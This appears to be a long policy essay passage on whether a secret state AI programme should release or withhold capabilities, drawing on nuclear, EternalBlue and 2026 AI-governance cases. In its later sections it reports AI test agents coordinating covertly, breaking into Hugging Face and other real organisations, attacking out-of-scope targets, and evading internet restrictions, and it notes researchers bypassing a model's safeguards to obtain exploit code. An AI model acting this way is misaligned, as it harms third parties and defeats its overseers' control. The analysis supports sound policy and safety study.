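| 5 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 500 | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 5,000 | 39.3% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

When the risk is small, it is roughly *N × p*, so ten times as many holders means ten times the risk. Choosing holders carefully can offset this by lowering *p*. For example, 5,000 holders with a *p* of 0.01% are about as dangerous as 50 with a *p* of 1%. Even without a leak, *N* tends to rise because more buyers can afford a capability as its cost falls.

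The risk also builds up over time. With 500 holders and a *p* of 0.01%, the chance of serious harm is 4.9% in one year and 39% over ten. If the holders use a service, its owner can shut it down after the first bad incident, but after an open release the risk continues until defences make the capability harmless.

The holders are never fully independent, though. If they all run the same model, a newly discovered way around its safeguards affects them all on the same day. If 100 holders each have a 1% chance of causing harm in a year, and those chances are independent, the chance of at least one harmful event is 63%. If they all fail together or not at all, the chance is only 1%, but a hundred harmful events then happen at once. The average is one harmful event a year in both cases, but emergency services that could cope with a single attack might not cope with a hundred.

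Holders also differ greatly in how likely they are to cause serious harm. A criminal group with a 20% chance of doing so adds about as much risk as 2,200 laboratories with a 0.01% chance each. Who gets the capability can therefore matter much more than how many do, and nobody can choose who gets it in an open release.

Adding holders can make each one less dangerous if some of them are defenders. Suppose access grows from 50 holders to 500, and the defenders among them fix enough weaknesses to cut *p* from 0.1% to 0.005%. The yearly risk then falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. A result like this depends on whether the released knowledge is more useful for attack or for defence.

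### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out conditions for telling whether attackers or defenders gain more from published research. The paper responds to a dispute about GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics cited the practice in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and then publish.

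Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have got the knowledge anyway, or if they can't apply it. Those who gain most can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what is released. A scientific insight mostly helps skilled groups that had nearly reached it themselves, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

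Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it, a good defence exists, and that defence can reach everyone who needs it. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and millions of machines install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret would do little to stop them.

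Many other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed that anyone with an ordinary key to certain buildings could work out the master key. Angry locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key systems.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, AI misuse often resembles a flaw in locks more than a flaw in software, because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case they cite, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no patch can change that. Automated detection may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it. When a University of Washington team used a detector to filter fake articles from its own model, the articles that got through were harder for the detector to catch, unless the team retrained it on many of them. A detector for fake voices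 might also need to monitor everybody's calls.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They don't measure how often, and they leave out the wider benefits of open science, which could still justify publication. They also wrote before AI became good at hacking. Defenders can patch the software flaws that a model exploits, so the argument is weaker for hacking than for fraud or biology. But Project Glasswing's backlog of unrepaired flaws suggests that patches arrive slowly when there are thousands of reports.

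Shevlane and Dafoe's clearest example of knowledge that favours attackers is uranium enrichment. If scientists had published the details in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own. They allow that fear of retaliation might have deterred some attacks. Enrichment research did get out of a secret programme, through civilian industry.

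### From Soviet prisoners to A. Q. Khan

Gas centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. The Manhattan Project tried them but abandoned them, partly because the trial machines kept breaking down. After the war, a group of captured scientists, including Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, solved many of the problems while working for the Soviet Union.

The Soviets released the group in the mid-1950s. The Wilson Center's *The History of the Gas Centrifuge and Its Role in Nuclear Proliferation* recounts that in 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission gave Zippe a contract to reproduce his secret Soviet work at the University of Virginia. He worked from memory, and the project was unclassified.

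*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes a February 1960 study by Union Carbide, the company that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory. The study found that a small secret centrifuge plant, able to supply a few weapons, would not be too difficult to build. It estimated that an advanced industrial country would need about five years to start producing bomb material, a country like Israel or Brazil about six and a half, and a country with little industry about eight if it had foreign help.

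The US government offered Zippe a choice between classified work and leaving the country. He went back to Germany and worked for a predecessor of Urenco, the European consortium that enriches uranium. Meanwhile, the US government persuaded West Germany, the Netherlands and Britain to classify centrifuge research. News of the talks leaked to a trade publication, and many more people learned from a front-page New York Times story that the technology was promising. By late 1966 only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with over 500,000 for information about nuclear weapons.

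This care in America did not protect the research in Europe. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole drawings from Urenco, and Pakistan used them in its weapons programme. Khan's network later spread the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. This is about the closest historical example of the hazard case, because a secret state programme's results reached civilian industry and a thief took them from there to four more governments.

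However, the theft may have mattered less than it seems, because Pakistan might eventually have developed centrifuges without it. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that better manufacturing tools and wider access to information have made basic centrifuges much easier to build. Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had gradually disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed the technology independently.

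Stolen drawings were also not enough. Burr points out that Khan's organisation needed secret purchasing networks to get equipment, and Kemp cites Libya as a country held back by its own institutions. Most countries that mastered centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp credits politics, since many of them valued their economic and security ties with countries that oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. This is encouraging about governments, but less so about a criminal gang with a copy of a model, because the gang has no such ties to lose.

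### What happened when governments shared nuclear technology openly

Governments have also deliberately given each other nuclear technology for peaceful use. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) covers more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Fuhrmann found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to get the bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the likelihood. Some of the causation might run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help.

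Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found no such link for nuclear power. He counted 28 countries that had a power reactor running or under construction at some point between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. He then compared countries with and without reactors, year by year, from 1954 to 2000:

| Situation in a given year | Cases (one country in one year) | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
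| --- | --- | --- |
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 0.17% |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| One running or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The last two rows seem to support Fuhrmann, but 0.51% of 780 is only four new weapons programmes. One of the four was Iran's, which began while the country's reactor project was dormant. Miller finds that without Iran the association is no longer close to statistical significance. He also ran nine models, six of them adjusted for differences such as wealth, industry or security threats. In seven of the nine, energy programmes slightly lowered the odds of seeking a bomb, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of them.

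Among countries that sought the bomb from 1954 onwards, four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes got it, compared with three of the eight without. Miller acknowledges that with so few cases, a real effect would be hard to detect.

Fuhrmann and Miller measured different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements of many kinds, and more than twenty countries in his data signed one about nuclear power without ever starting to build a reactor. Miller looked only at power programmes. He agrees that these programmes make a country technically better able to build weapons, but he thinks two political effects cancel this out. Inspectors and intelligence agencies watch countries with reactors, and those countries depend on imports that sanctions could cut off. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power programmes, and only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

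For AI, both effects exist when people use a model through a supervised service, because the provider can monitor customers and cut off those who misuse it. An open release removes both effects, except that anyone who needs many chips still depends on the few companies that make them. So Miller's evidence is reassuring about supervised access to a state's AI, but open weights are closer to the knowledge that worried Fuhrmann, which a country keeps even if its suppliers stop cooperating.

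Monitoring also works less well on people who avoid the approved channel. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed. According to Miller, American intelligence underestimated the programme partly because it expected Iraq to pursue weapons through nuclear energy.

### EternalBlue

Nuclear technology spreads over decades, but a secret hacking tool called EternalBlue went from publication to worldwide misuse in four weeks. The NSA had built it to exploit a flaw in Microsoft's Windows and, The Washington Post reported in 2017, had used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained this and other tools, and published EternalBlue in April 2017.

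Other people used it twice on a large scale. In May, the WannaCry attack locked computers and demanded payment in at least 150 countries, according to Fortune (2017). The US and British governments later blamed North Korea. The British health department put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million, and the cyber-risk modelling company Cyence estimated that worldwide losses could reach $4 billion.

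In June an attack called NotPetya combined the leaked tools with other ways of spreading. IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers EternalPulsar malware* lists it with WannaCry among attacks that used the NSA's exploits. It was aimed at Ukraine but also crippled companies elsewhere, and the US and British governments attributed it to Russia, as Meyer (2018), in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*, reported. The estimates of its damage cover different losses:

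- Companies that disclosed their losses reported at least $1.2 billion by the end of 2017, according to a review by the Council on Foreign Relations. The shipping company Maersk lost $200 to $300 million. The drug maker Merck lost $300 million in one quarter, expected to lose about as much in the next, and had to borrow vaccines from a US government stockpile.
- An estimate of the total damage, which Auto Remarketing's *3 suggestions for handling cybercrime from 3 New York Fed economists* repeats, is $10 billion.
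- Customers of the companies that were hit lost another $15 billion, according to the first version of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Roland (2020), in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, reported. The revised version, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva's *Pirates without Borders*, finds that the disruption to customers amplified the initial fall in profits fourfold.

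These figures overlap, so adding them up would count some of the damage twice. The leak did not cause all of the damage, because NotPetya also spread using stolen passwords, and Russian military hackers could presumably have found another tool.

The case shows the limits of relying on patches. Microsoft had released a fix in March, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool, two months before WannaCry and more than three before NotPetya, but many organisations had not installed it. If a secret AI programme found thousands of such flaws and the list leaked, victims would have less warning, because most of the flaws would have no patch.

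But EternalBlue is also evidence against leaving dangerous tools with the state. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed the American government for stockpiling software flaws that it often could not keep secret. If the NSA had told Microsoft years earlier about the flaw EternalBlue exploited, the leaked tool would have been far less useful.

### Biological weapons: expert help and novice hands

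AI could give a non-expert the explanations that a specialist would. In testimony to the US Senate, Jim Mitre of RAND called this the danger of a "malicious mentor" that guides non-experts through making a weapon. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) lists it among five problems AGI would cause. By mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had added safeguards to their best models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

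Models do very well on written tests. In April 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners reported that OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8% of difficult practical questions about virology. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities.

Access to AI models did not significantly help novices with laboratory work in a trial published in February 2026. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of tasks resembling the work needed to produce a virus, and randomly assigned them to have access to AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group.

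That result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but not about much else. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The participants were also beginners with limited time, whereas a determined group could practise for years or recruit someone with training. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by October 2026.

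Developers are now more worried about people who already have resources. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This fits with the trial if AI mostly helps groups with some trained staff. Such a group might gain a lot, while a beginner can't carry out the advice and a leading state laboratory doesn't need it.

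### Hacking, and what happens to safeguards

In hacking, advice and execution are nearly the same, because a model can write the attack and run it. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk, the highest in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

AISI tested an earlier version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reported that in 29.2% of runs the model attacked targets outside its assignment through software those targets trusted. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, did this in 6.3% of runs. The test was fully simulated, so no real systems were at risk, but it gives some idea of what someone who stole the weights might get.

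When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious accounts and close them. It loses these controls over any copy of the weights that someone else holds. The model's training to refuse remains, but the House committees estimate that this is cheap to remove. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo, although a user may be able to supply the missing facts.

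A state programme might never have added such safeguards. Intelligence officers want a hacking model that doesn't refuse requests, so a leaked version could be more dangerous from the start than a model stolen from a company.

### AI agents that broke into real systems

Until 2026, accidental harm from AI systems was mostly theoretical. From 11 to 13 July that year, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models online. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it.

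In an investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test scored them, and less to steal the answers.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, the earliest in April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. Later that month OpenAI reported that another agent had got around the restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company paused training and tool use for its most capable models.

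These incidents show that accidents are common even among the holders with the most money and expertise. None caused mass harm, so they don't establish *p*, the yearly chance of serious harm from one holder. At least two of the few leading developers had unauthorised intrusions within a year, and OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack to identify the cause. If thousands of organisations ran agents of this quality, many would have weaker monitoring, and some would probably never learn what their agents had done.

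The same incidents weaken the case for keeping such systems inside one secret programme. A state would have to test its agents too and could make the same mistakes. Outsiders learned about the July attack because the victim disclosed it, and METR could investigate because OpenAI gave it access. If agents from a classified programme had broken into Hugging Face, the victim might never have found out who was responsible, and the government would have had good reason not to tell it.

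### States are dangerous holders too

The hazard case is weakest when it assumes that a capability held by a state is safely contained. The two attacks that used EternalBlue were possible only because an American agency lost the tool, but the US and British governments attributed the attacks to North Korea and Russia. In the many-holders calculation, a state that intends to use a capability can have a higher *p* than thousands of ordinary companies.

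Governments also have accidents, and they hide them. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until the 1990s. In 2001 letters containing anthrax sent to American politicians and journalists killed five people. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove this.

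When a capability stays secret, the number of holders, *N*, is at least one, and may be several if other governments have stolen it. Whether a few powerful holders who answer to almost nobody are worse than a larger number of weaker ones depends on the capability. Very few organisations could use a model to overthrow a government or fight a war, and most of them are states, so civilian access adds little to that danger. Far more people could use one to rob a bank or attack a hospital's computers, so the number of holders matters a great deal for those crimes.

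Physical bottlenecks also limit the danger, but more in some fields than in others. Making a biological weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks still failed. Hacking requires little more than a computer, so leaked cyber capabilities are likely to cause harm first, even if biological ones could eventually cause more.

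These bottlenecks may not last. Building centrifuges once took some of the best engineering in the world, but by Kemp's account that barrier had gone within about thirty years, mostly because ordinary manufacturing improved. Automated laboratories could remove a similar barrier in biology by replacing the hands-on skill that the novices in the 2026 trial lacked, though nobody has measured how soon this could happen.

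## Releasing some results and withholding others

A government that ran a secret AGI programme could give hospitals and software companies the results that protect them and keep the attack tools secret. This would work only if officials could tell the two apart and the protective results were useful without the rest.

### Speeding up protective work

The general idea is called differential technology development. Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that people should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. The aim is to change the order in which technologies arrive, so none has to be stopped permanently. For example, a vaccine is far more useful if it exists a year before an engineered virus than if it arrives a year after.

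*Differential Technology Development* (Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce risk. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the harm it does, and substitutes do the same job at lower risk. A state AI programme might have a safety technology that keeps an AI agent inside its test environment, a defensive tool that repairs faulty software, and a substitute such as a narrow drug-design model that can't write malware.

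Simple arithmetic shows when a release helps. Suppose it brings protection forward by *p* months and brings the dangerous capability forward by *c* months. The time that defenders have before the capability arrives then changes by

*p − c*

A purely protective result has a *c* of zero, but a safety method that also doubles the efficiency of training does not. If civilian computing power grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, that doubling equals ln 2 / ln 15 years of progress, or about three months. Releasing the method then gives defenders more time only if it brings protection forward by more than three months. Officials would have to guess both *c* and *p*, and the people who developed the method would probably be optimistic about *p*.

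### How well each kind of result separates

| What the programme holds | What it could release | What might go out with it | How well they separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security tools | Finished patches and hardened software | The location of each flaw | Well, if users install patches quickly |
| Test results | A warning that a capability exists | An existence proof | Well for a short warning, badly for a full report |
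| Safety methods | Ways to monitor and restrain models | Better performance | Depends on the method |
| Served access | Answers from a filtered model | Material for distillation | Fairly well, while the operator stays in control |
| Algorithmic insights | A description of the method | The same gain for everyone who can use it | Badly |
| Model weights | The model | Every ability it has, including those its safeguards block | Hardly at all |

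Even patches, the easiest case, reveal the flaws they fix. Attackers routinely compare a program's old and new versions to find what the maker fixed, then attack people who haven't updated.

With test results, the level of detail matters most. A state could tell water companies that a model can now break into their control systems, and perhaps which equipment is at risk. It could withhold the prompts that got the model to do it, which the companies don't need and an attacker would want.

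A partial release can also draw attention to what is missing. Soviet readers, for example, noticed that a sentence had been deleted from the Smyth Report. Officials could avoid this by withholding whole subjects, but that would keep more of the harmless research secret.

### Methods that make a model both safer and more capable

The best-known example of failed separation is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training then makes the first model more likely to give answers that the second scores highly. Several of the method's developers wanted to make AI follow human intentions.

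It also made language models much easier to sell. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with a similar method, came out later that year and set off much of the present competition. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has argued that it sped up AI only slightly because simpler techniques would have worked nearly as well. If so, *c* was small, but nobody could have measured it in advance.

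The overlap is hard to avoid because making a model more reliable also makes it more useful. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 5% of steps has about a 36% chance of finishing a 20-step task without a serious mistake. Cutting the error rate to 1% raises that chance to 82%. The improvement helps a gang using an agent to carry out a 20-step network intrusion as much as it helps a hospital using one to process referrals.

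Research into how models work can have the same effect. Anthropic researchers described small circuits that language models use to continue repeated patterns, and tests based on such circuits then helped improve H3, a more efficient architecture.

Other safety methods are easier to separate from capabilities. A monitor that reads an agent's actions and raises an alarm does little to make the agent more capable. The same is true of a data centre design that makes weights hard to copy, or a technique for removing a model's knowledge of pathogens. A state could publish these with a *c* close to zero. Attackers, or the models themselves, might still learn how to evade a monitor whose design is public, but the state could publish the design and keep some of the monitor's test cases secret.

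### What the atomic scientists released

The US government faced a similar sorting problem in late 1945, when it had a huge store of secret research that scientists were eager to publish. General Groves appointed a committee under Richard Tolman, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who had advised him during the war. The members included Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer.

The Tolman Committee sorted the research by topic. It recommended releasing some topics immediately, put others in a middle group whose release would help the country in the long run, and kept the rest secret for the time being. Much basic physics, chemistry and medical research could be released, while weapon design and the production of bomb material stayed secret. Reviewers then checked papers against a written guide, so they didn't have to reargue national security for each one.

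The committee thought that close control of scientific information might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but that secrecy would badly weaken the United States over about twenty years. Its members were scientists who had their own reasons to want to publish, although several also knew better than almost anyone how valuable the secrets were.

Dividing nuclear research by topic worked because a paper on the medical effects of radiation doesn't help anyone shape plutonium. AI research is harder to divide this way because the same training method can improve both a model's French and its hacking. A guide organised by topic would therefore work best for applications, such as pathogen design, and worst for general methods.

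### Secret from the moment of creation

Congress went further in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called restricted data. It covers the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of their fuel and the use of that fuel to generate power. Lawyers call information in this category "born secret" because it is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it, and stays secret until the government decides that publishing it is safe.

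The US government has rarely classified purely private work. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed.

The born-secret rule faced its hardest test in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. No higher court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

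*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the act as a precedent for a law classifying AI research. Congress would define a category of dangerous research, and an agency would write a guide to its boundaries. The agency would license companies to work inside the category and give their staff security clearances. Anyone who published a covered result without permission would face penalties like those for disclosing other classified information.

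Finding qualified reviewers would be a bigger obstacle than the volume of papers. Spending two hours on each of the 20,000 papers that researchers send to NeurIPS in a year would take about 22 full-time staff. But these reviewers would have to recognise which results matter, and people who can do that are the ones an AGI programme would most want to hire. Much AI research also never becomes a paper. It is in code, chat messages and records of failed experiments, all of which would also be secret from the moment they were created.

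### What the US Constitution allows

A state programme could silence its own staff fairly easily. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an agreement that required Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to submit his writing for review before publication. Similar agreements could bind researchers who join a secret AI programme, including its contractors' employees.

Outsiders who discover the same thing are harder to restrain, because courts presume that blocking publication in advance (a "prior restraint") violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher write that a ban on publishing research would survive only if the government showed that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

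The requirement that the harm be "immediate" would probably be the difficult one to meet. A working recipe for a dangerous virus might meet it, but a method that makes training three times as efficient probably wouldn't, since someone would have to spend months and a lot of money using it before anyone was hurt. Courts may therefore be least willing to suppress the insights that could do most to spread dangerous capabilities.

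Weights may have less legal protection than methods. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged the export rules that stopped him from freely publishing an encryption program. A district court agreed that his source code was speech. Mark and Scher point out that the appeal court did not extend this to object code, the version that machines run and people don't normally read. Weights look more like object code, so Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but probably not weights. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding precedent.

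They think any of these schemes would need a new law, because courts expect Congress to authorise decisions of such importance explicitly. They also warn that normal agency rule-making might be too slow for AI. Scher works at MIRI, which wants frontier development halted, but the analysis openly acknowledges how hard a research ban would be to defend. An American law would also not stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing the same result.

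### Two tools that the NSA gave away

The NSA has released several programs from its own work, including two security tools that civilians still use widely. In December 2000 it published Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), an addition to the Linux operating system. Normally, a program can do whatever the user who runs it is allowed to do. SELinux adds a policy that limits each program separately, so an attacker who takes over a web server still can't read the payroll files. Linux developers adopted it in 2003, and it now helps protect Android phones.

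SELinux, which the NSA developed, is one of the best historical cases for selective release. It is a defensive tool, it works without any secret knowledge, and publishing it gave attackers very little help. People who distrusted the NSA could also read the source code.

Ghidra, which the agency released in March 2019, is less clearly defensive. It turns a finished program back into something close to readable source code. Defenders use it to study malicious software, but attackers can also use it to look for flaws. Commercial tools already did much of this, but the best-known one was expensive, so the release mainly helped people who couldn't afford it. WikiLeaks had revealed Ghidra's existence two years earlier. Within hours of the release, a security researcher found that one of its settings left users' computers open to attack.

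In both cases the NSA released a general tool but kept secret the flaws it had found, such as the one behind EternalBlue. The tools stayed useful, but everyone remained exposed to flaws the agency knew about. The earlier release of the Data Encryption Standard followed the same pattern, because the cipher resisted a secret attack to which other ciphers were still vulnerable.

An agency that also spies may hide a back door in the technology it releases. In 2013, press reports based on Edward Snowden's documents indicated that the NSA had promoted a random number generator with a weakness it could exploit, and the US standards body later withdrew the generator. Outsiders had noticed the possible back door in 2007 because the design was public. A back door in a model's weights would be much harder to find, so if a state released a "safe" model, independent experts would need to examine how it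 was trained.

### The order of June 2026

The US government now decides who gets early access to some dangerous capabilities, although companies own the models. The arrangement comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has several parts:

- Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The process doesn't cover biology or loss of control.
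- Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Public release may come later still.
- Developers and the government choose the trusted partners together.
- Nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing of new models.

Earlier drafts of the executive order asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it creates a lot of machinery.

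The order also set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws, check them and distribute patches. The White House launched it in July under the name GOLD EAGLE. The clearinghouse is close to what differential technology development recommends, because it uses a dangerous ability to repair software. However, the NSA helps to shape the clearinghouse and also has uses for unpatched flaws. The order doesn't say who decides if the agency wants to keep a flaw secret, though there is a separate, long-standing government process for such cases.

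The rules for the voluntary scheme are secret. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished and unclassified, but wouldn't say what was in it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework, the list of participants, the terms they agreed to and the criteria for granting access, but not the classified benchmarks.

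According to TechRadar, the White House argues that parts of the evaluation must stay secret and that some tests could contain classified information. That is a good reason to withhold test questions, which could teach attackers something and would be useless once developers had trained on them. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A list of partners could help foreign spies choose targets, but Anthropic has published the names of its main Project Glasswing partners, so at least one developer thinks this risk is tolerable.

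*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes the government's first response as 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unknown, including which models it covers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large AI companies have read the framework, but open-source developers were largely left out. The large companies can therefore prepare for its rules while excluded developers can't, which gives them an advantage unrelated to safety.

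### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the government used a different, compulsory power. On 9 June Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was released to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners for defensive work. The company was already trying to release the useful part of a model and withhold the dangerous part.

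On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Protect Democracy says the company had ninety minutes to comply, and that the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

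The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that every model it then tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

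On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", in a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes. The controls ended on 30 June. Lutnick's announcement, in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, cited the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong people. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

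Most of the detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the danger look small. If its comparison is right, the suspension took a tool away from defenders for two weeks or more without hindering attackers, who could have used another model. The government might reply that an official who learns of one way past a filter can't know that evening whether it leads to anything worse. A short suspension could be reasonable on those grounds, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics, and a fairer process would have told the company what the evidence was.

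The episode is partly encouraging for anyone who wants people to be able to use a model without possessing it. Anthropic could withdraw the model from hundreds of millions of people in an evening and later return it with a better filter. It could have done neither if the weights had been published. But nationality was a crude test of who was dangerous, and one department could apply it without first convincing anyone else. At about the same time, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

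### Selling answers and keeping the model

A state could do deliberately what Anthropic did with Fable 5. It would keep the weights of its model at a guarded site and license a few companies to sell access. Each company would check its customers, filter questions and answers, and keep records. An agency would set the conditions and could cancel a licence.

Civilian nuclear power began in a similar way. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies see some restricted data, run licensed reactors and sell the electricity. The government kept ownership of the fuel, which a bomb-maker would want, for another ten years.

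The same arrangement would protect secrets less well for AI. Customers cannot learn about a reactor from its electricity, but they can use a model's answers to help train a copy, even if each customer's use is limited. Customers would also have to send their questions to a government's computers, where a foreign drug company might reasonably suspect that an intelligence agency was reading them. The companies and countries that most need an alternative might therefore be the least willing to use the service.

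Checking is the weak point, because the agency that licenses the model would belong to the government that built it. Outside auditors could help. Six companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A licensing scheme could also require the state's own laboratory to hire outside auditors, who would report to the legislature.

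### An Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, William MacAskill proposes spreading control over several countries. His model is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Most members couldn't have launched a satellite, but they owned a share of the system and could use it.

The founding members of MacAskill's project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential for making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would ban other frontier training.

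Votes would follow ownership. The United States would have 52%, enough to win an ordinary vote alone. The other founders would have 15% together, countries in good standing 10%, and later investors 23%, though companies among those investors couldn't vote. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or publishing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

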